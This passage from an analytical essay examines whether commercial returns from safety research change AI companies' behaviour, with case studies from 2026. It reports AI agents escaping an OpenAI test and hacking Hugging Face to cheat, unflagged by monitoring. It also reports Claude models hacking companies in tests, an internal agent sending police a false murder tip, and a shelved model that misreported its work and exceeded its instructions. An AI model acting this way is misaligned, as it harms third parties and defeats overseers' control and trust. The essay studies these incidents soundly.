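The worked example shows only the downside of publishing, because the leak makes the rival faster but doesn't directly make its system safer. A published method that makes every system much less dangerous could easily be worth the lost incentive.

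Even a plain warning can help a rival. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that discovers a dangerous capability in its own system. A public warning lets other people fix the weakness, but it also suggests that the lab is ahead, which may lead a competitor to speed up. In the model, labs with the most valuable leads stay silent more often because they have the most to lose. Ding's example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos model had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI then expanded its own program giving trusted users access to cybersecurity tools. Public records don't show whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

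Ding found that paying labs to report dangers can make the race worse. As long as the competitor only sometimes responds, doubling a lab's total benefit from reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the competitor speed up, so warnings set off four times as many rushes. A confidential channel for reports can reduce the number of rushes per public warning. If a lab's only reward for a warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, the warnings it gives do reduce the expected risk, because the lab would keep quiet if they didn't.

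Companies could share the cost of research that they all expect to use. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, this works best when each firm benefits fully from the other's research. The table shows that in that case, firms that decide together do almost three times as much research as firms that decide separately. Published safety research is close to that case. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reports that members of the Frontier Model Forum already support independent research through an AI Safety Fund and have a voluntary agreement to share information. Felstead thinks companies could go further by testing each other's models, reporting accidents to one another, pooling computing power or agreeing to pause at certain danger signs.

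The main legal obstacle to cooperation is antitrust law, because an agreement to delay dangerous models could look like a cartel restricting supply. Felstead argues that the mere possibility of a lawsuit may discourage cooperation, and he proposes clearer official guidance and legal protection for genuine safety work. Concern about collusion has some basis, since d'Aspremont and Jacquemin found that firms that also coordinate their production sell less than firms that cooperate only on research.

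A patent lets a company publish a method and charge others for using it, which in principle solves the dilemma. Lucking and colleagues call patents "highly imperfect" at closing the gap between private and social returns. They may work especially badly for AI safety. A company trains its models on its own servers, where a patent holder can't easily see which methods it uses. A license fee would also make the safer method more expensive, and a careless competitor could avoid the fee by not using the method.

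A law can hold every competitor to the same safety requirement, as seat belt laws do. In the worked example with full leakage, where the difference in speed decides the race, suppose a law requires both firms to put at least 2/3 of their effort into safety. Each still wins half the time, but its chance of winning without disaster rises from 1/4 to 1/3. Both firms are better off, although neither would have made the change alone. Bueno de Mesquita gives this as a reason companies might sincerely ask for regulation.

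A rule that requires safety research leaves labs free to race with the rest of their resources. In Gan's main scenario, labs put 5% of their computing power into safety research. Requiring every lab to put in 25% reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. If a common rule also slows the labs down, the chance falls to about 4%.

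## How AI companies have behaved

Anthropic is the best available test of whether returns from safety research allow a company to be more careful. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other OpenAI employees left to start it, partly because they thought OpenAI focused too much on commercial products and too little on safety. Five years later it was earning billions of dollars from businesses, some of which preferred its models because they seemed more secure. If such earnings ease competitive pressure, Anthropic should have become more willing to slow down when its rivals didn't.

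### What business customers were buying

Kahn (2025) reports in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* that Amodei sees "synergies" between safety research and selling to businesses. A bank wants a model that follows instructions, keeps secrets and doesn't invent facts, and safety researchers work on all three problems. Amodei also thinks selling to businesses creates better incentives than selling to consumers, because firms that earn money from people's attention are tempted to make their products addictive.

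Several large customers explained to Kahn what drew them to Anthropic's Claude models or what they gained from them.

| Customer | Attraction or benefit |
|---|---|
| Salesforce | Its own customers, especially in finance and health care, felt Claude was more secure |
| Figma | Claude wrote better code for a new design product |
| IBM | Claude could work with its code in older languages such as COBOL |
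| Microsoft | Claude handled spreadsheets and presentations better |
| Novo Nordisk | Compiling a clinical trial report took minutes instead of 12 to 15 weeks |

Of the five companies, only Salesforce mentioned security. A journalist picked them, so the ratio means little, but Kahn also concluded that Claude was winning business customers largely because it did their work better, especially coding. Anthropic's partnership with Amazon helped too, since many businesses already kept their data on Amazon's servers.

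Market-share figures don't show why customers chose Anthropic. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, published a survey that gave the company about a third of the business market, against 25% for OpenAI and about 20% for Google. OpenAI disputed the survey and pointed out that it had more than a million business customers, but a customer count doesn't measure spending. Figures that the two companies gave their own investors are better evidence. Anthropic reported $3.1 billion in revenue from businesses that build software on its models, and OpenAI reported $2.9 billion, so Anthropic was probably slightly ahead in that market.

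The summer of 2026 offers a rough test of whether customers reward safety. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, so customers who cared most about safety had a reason to move to Anthropic. Yet *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic did worse than OpenAI in the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 45% in three months, but that was a slowdown, which Mowshowitz attributes mainly to the quality of its models compared with its rivals'. Customers disliked several of Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's Astra model was impressive. Anthropic also had safety problems that summer, which weakens the test, but the results still suggest that customers care more about what a model can do than about its developer's safety record.

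Safety and performance are hard to separate, though. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers choose Claude because they trust it to do what they ask. That trust may be a result of alignment research, but any company would want to sell a model that does what customers ask.

### What Anthropic told investors

In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic said in it that its focus on safety may attract businesses, and that delaying releases could slow it relative to its rivals. In the earlier inequality, sB + eH > C, the first effect concerns the captured return and the second concerns the profit a company gives up. Anthropic didn't tell investors which effect was larger.

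Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risk factors in the company's prospectus. They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and the possibility that the whole insurance industry couldn't cover the worst accident. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a risk's appearance there is little evidence of its size.

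Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also noted that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI help build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Amodei had recently said the industry must slow this same process down. A prospectus is meant to attract investors, so it may understate what the company would sacrifice. Even so, the filing hardly supports the idea that safety revenue has made Anthropic feel secure.

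The filing also describes a case in which Anthropic did accept a loss. The company had refused to let the US government use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a national security risk. Anthropic warned investors that other customers might delay purchases or not buy at all. Conviction is the most natural explanation for the refusal, though refusing may also have helped Anthropic with some customers and recruits. But the dispute was about how a customer could use the models and had little to do with returns from safety research.

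### What company researchers study

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared what AI companies and universities publish. They collected generative AI papers dated January 2020 to March 2025 from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They credited each institution by its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

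Strauss and colleagues then searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words connected with high-risk uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These topics accounted for 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. They concluded that companies severely neglect these topics. That conclusion seems too strong for a gap of two percentage points, since universities rarely studied them either.

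The differences between topics are more informative. The table converts the researchers' counts into papers per thousand.

| Topic | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including false statements and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |

Companies published on accuracy at twice the rate of universities, but on misinformation at only a third of their rate. We would expect this pattern if profits from products guided companies' research, because paying customers soon notice when a model writes broken code, whereas misinformation mostly harms other people. But the company figures rest on only 24 papers on accuracy and 8 on misinformation, and a keyword search misses any paper that uses different words.

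Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability overall than universities did, 16% against 12%. Much of this work was on alignment and on testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues attribute that emphasis partly to commercial incentives and partly to a belief in existential risk, which they think distracts from present harms. People who share that belief would welcome the emphasis. Both motives favor alignment research, so counting papers can't show which matters more.

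The count also leaves out research that companies keep to themselves. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay based partly on conversations with current and former employees, gives a mixed picture.

- At OpenAI, Calvin French-Owen wrote in 2025 that most of the safety work wasn't published. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of the research relevant to existential risk was. Steven Adler, who had left, recalled resistance to publishing work that drew attention to such risks.
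- Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to the Financial Times.
- At Anthropic, one researcher described a policy of publishing safety research even when it hurt the company commercially. Another said that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it up.

According to the essay, ordinary reasons probably explain most of the unpublished work. Writing a good paper takes time, and some findings would help attackers. But the essay also lists commercial motives, including keeping an advantage over rivals and avoiding embarrassment. If a company finds a safety method that is too expensive to use, publishing it invites people to ask why the company isn't using it.

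Something similar has happened with self-driving cars. The essay cites interviews by Sandhaus and colleagues in which people in that industry described safety knowledge as a private competitive advantage, and one called crash data "the new gold". If AI companies come to think the same way, they would share less of their safety knowledge as safety became a better selling point.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

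In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more dangerous. It promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm until it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. It removed that promise in February 2026. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

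Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds, which weakened its case for asking others to act. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, the research institute RAND had judged that the strictest level of protection against model theft was "currently not possible".

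Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent safeguards. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, since admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund would rather Anthropic honestly change a promise than break it, but they feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely take a harsher view and think it broke its commitments.

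Anthropic's recent history counts against the hope that spillovers ease competition. At the end of 2025 it was on course for revenue of almost $10 billion a year, more than ten times what it had earned in 2024, and Amodei was crediting safety with some of the company's appeal. Two months later, the company decided that promising to stop alone was too risky. Although its revenue had grown, it also had more to lose by falling behind.

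The company kept its existing safeguards, which it said had come at "reasonable costs", and promised to match a competitor's more effective safeguard if it could do so at a similar cost. So it kept the cheaper measures and made the expensive ones depend on what others did, much as the equilibrium argument predicts, although some of the expensive ones may have been impossible however much it spent.

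Anthropic says, however, that the old policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Few customers would pay extra for such filters. Within months of the policy's publication, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies. Conviction, a wish to shape future regulation and concern for reputation are more plausible explanations for both results than product returns.

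### After the attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face began during an OpenAI test, when AI agents escaped and broke into other companies' systems to cheat on the test. OpenAI said it had deliberately left safeguards off. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Claude models hacked three companies during Anthropic's tests, which ran without the monitoring and filters that protect the public versions.

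Testers have good reason to turn off some safeguards in such a test, because they can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. But monitoring doesn't stop a model from trying, so Anthropic could have left it on. OpenAI's own report showed that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Customers would notice if the safeguards on the public versions failed, but nobody was paying for protection inside the laboratory. This fits the product-return explanation, although haste or a simple mistake would explain it too.

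OpenAI then invited two outside groups to investigate, published a technical report and, after another escape in September, paused training for the second time in three months. Customers had not obviously asked for any of these steps. Anthropic searched its old logs and found that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

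In October, after Anthropic disclosed those incidents, the White House ordered frontier companies to report any known cases of rogue AI immediately and to help the organizations affected. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, calls this the closest the Trump administration had come to imposing a requirement on them. The administration's earlier requests were officially voluntary, but it had strongly implied that it might restrict the products of companies that refused. It is therefore hard to tell whether a company that volunteered information in August was acting on principle or trying to avoid such an order.

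Kahn also describes growing support for strict liability, which would make an AI company pay for harm its systems cause even if it had been careful. Owners of dangerous animals already face this rule in many places. In the inequality, strict liability would raise e, the share of the harm the company bears. But a company can't pay more than it has. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its owners would bear at most a tenth of it. Fear of liability can therefore explain care about ordinary accidents better than care about the worst ones. The damage in the Hugging Face attack was small, so if OpenAI was worried about liability, it was probably thinking of the next attack.

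AI companies' profits may also reach safety work through philanthropy. Redwood Research, one of the two groups that investigated the attack, relies on a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the foundation's chief executive expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares. Some of that could pay for safety research that no company would fund. But the money would come from AI's success in general, whether or not safety research contributed to it, and it would make the income of groups that investigate AI companies depend on those companies' value.

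### OpenAI shelves a model

In September 2026 OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch by October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a new model because of safety. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

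Canceling a release is a real sacrifice and more convincing than a statement of principle, but OpenAI's decision is consistent with every explanation. Businesses don't want an agent that lies about its work, so OpenAI might have canceled the model just to protect its reputation for quality. A lawyer would have worried about releasing an agent known to exceed its instructions a few months after other OpenAI agents had attacked a company, and officials were watching. OpenAI's researchers had also raised the concerns themselves, which suggests that at least some of the people involved were acting from conviction.

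The sacrifice was also fairly small. OpenAI expected its next models to be more capable, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it lost only weeks and kept its competitive position. A more revealing case would be a model whose only fault was something customers would never see, such as the ability to help someone build a weapon.

Nothing in OpenAI's explanation suggests that money from earlier safety research made the decision easier. But alignment research did matter, because without tests for deception OpenAI might not have known that the model had become worse.

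### Amodei's call to slow down

Two weeks before OpenAI's decision, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the pace at which they make AI more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

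Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. According to Amodei, a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. He was therefore looking to coordination to ease the competitive pressure that safety revenue was supposed to ease.

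Skeptics saw a commercial motive in the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A leader has less to fear from a general slowdown than a company trying to catch up does. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, thought the proposal would keep competitors out, but also noted that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed with it within hours. They had reason to object if the plan mainly protected Anthropic's lead. They may have shared Amodei's fears or expected that nothing binding would come of the proposal.

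Anthropic later went further than its first commitment. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), it delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. This is the best evidence of restraint among the events of 2026, though the company also has a commercial interest in preventing the theft of its most valuable property.

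Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks the voluntary wait is far too short. He calculates that the waits would total only 84 days even if humanity had six more generations of models before it lost control.

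The ratio between the two waits is a rough measure of competitive pressure. Anthropic's chief executive would accept a wait four to six times as long as the company's own if every rival had to wait too. The ratio is only rough because he may be asking for more than he expects to get, and because Anthropic describes its own wait as an experiment. But if safety research had relieved most of the pressure, the two waits should be much closer in length.

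*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a different form of commercial benefit from safety, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He says many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. On this account, behaving well helps Anthropic recruit, and its rivals copy it because they want the same staff. Copying removes Anthropic's advantage but spreads the practice, so it would help with safety even if Anthropic kept none of the commercial return.

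Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants them to. Amodei concedes a larger problem, which is that a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but leading also speeds up the field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't.

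### How to tell the motives apart

The same action can come from several motives, but each motive predicts a somewhat different pattern over time.

| Main motive | Where safety money goes | When it rises |
|---|---|---|
| Product returns | Faults that customers notice | When customers will pay more for safety |
| Fear of liability | Harm that a court could trace to the company | After accidents, lawsuits and changes in the law |
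| Regulation | Whatever the rules cover | As a rule or a threat of one approaches |
| Conviction | Dangers that may never affect sales or lawsuits | When researchers learn of a new danger |

Comparing safety spending before and after the Hugging Face attack would help show why companies fund safety research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI raised safety research from 6% of its research computing to 12% in the following six months, while a rival went from 8% to 10%. Both companies faced the same public and government alarm, which could explain 2 points of each company's increase. OpenAI's other 4 points would more likely come from its own liability or embarrassment, or from what its staff had learned. If its share fell back to 6% after press coverage faded, conviction would be a poor explanation for the increase.

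The comparison is flawed because Amodei urged every company to behave as if the attack had happened to it. A rival that took his advice would also raise its spending, which would hide part of the effect. Figures from well before the attack would help show whether the two companies were already moving apart.

Trends in safety spending also depend on whether one measures dollars or the share of the research budget. If a company's research budget grows from $2 billion to $6 billion and its safety budget from $200 million to $300 million, it can truthfully announce that it spends 50% more on safety, even though safety's share has fallen from 10% to 5%. A company can also raise either figure by relabeling product work as safety research. The most useful number would cover only work that customers don't pay for, such as looking for hidden goals in a model that already sells well.

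To find out whether spillovers themselves change behavior, one would look at what a company did after a safety method began to make money. Incidents can't answer this question because they also affect fear and regulation. Resistance to prompt injection, for example, became a selling point for Anthropic in late 2025. If the company then increased its spending on safety research that doesn't sell by more than its general growth would explain, the returns may have paid for extra safety. An increase only in spending on prompt injection would mean that the returns paid for a better product.

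Companies don't regularly publish budgets detailed enough for outsiders to check this. Williams and Freund have suggested that Anthropic commit to a minimum staff or investment for its safety goals. Such a commitment would require the company to count safety work separately, and the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could check the count.
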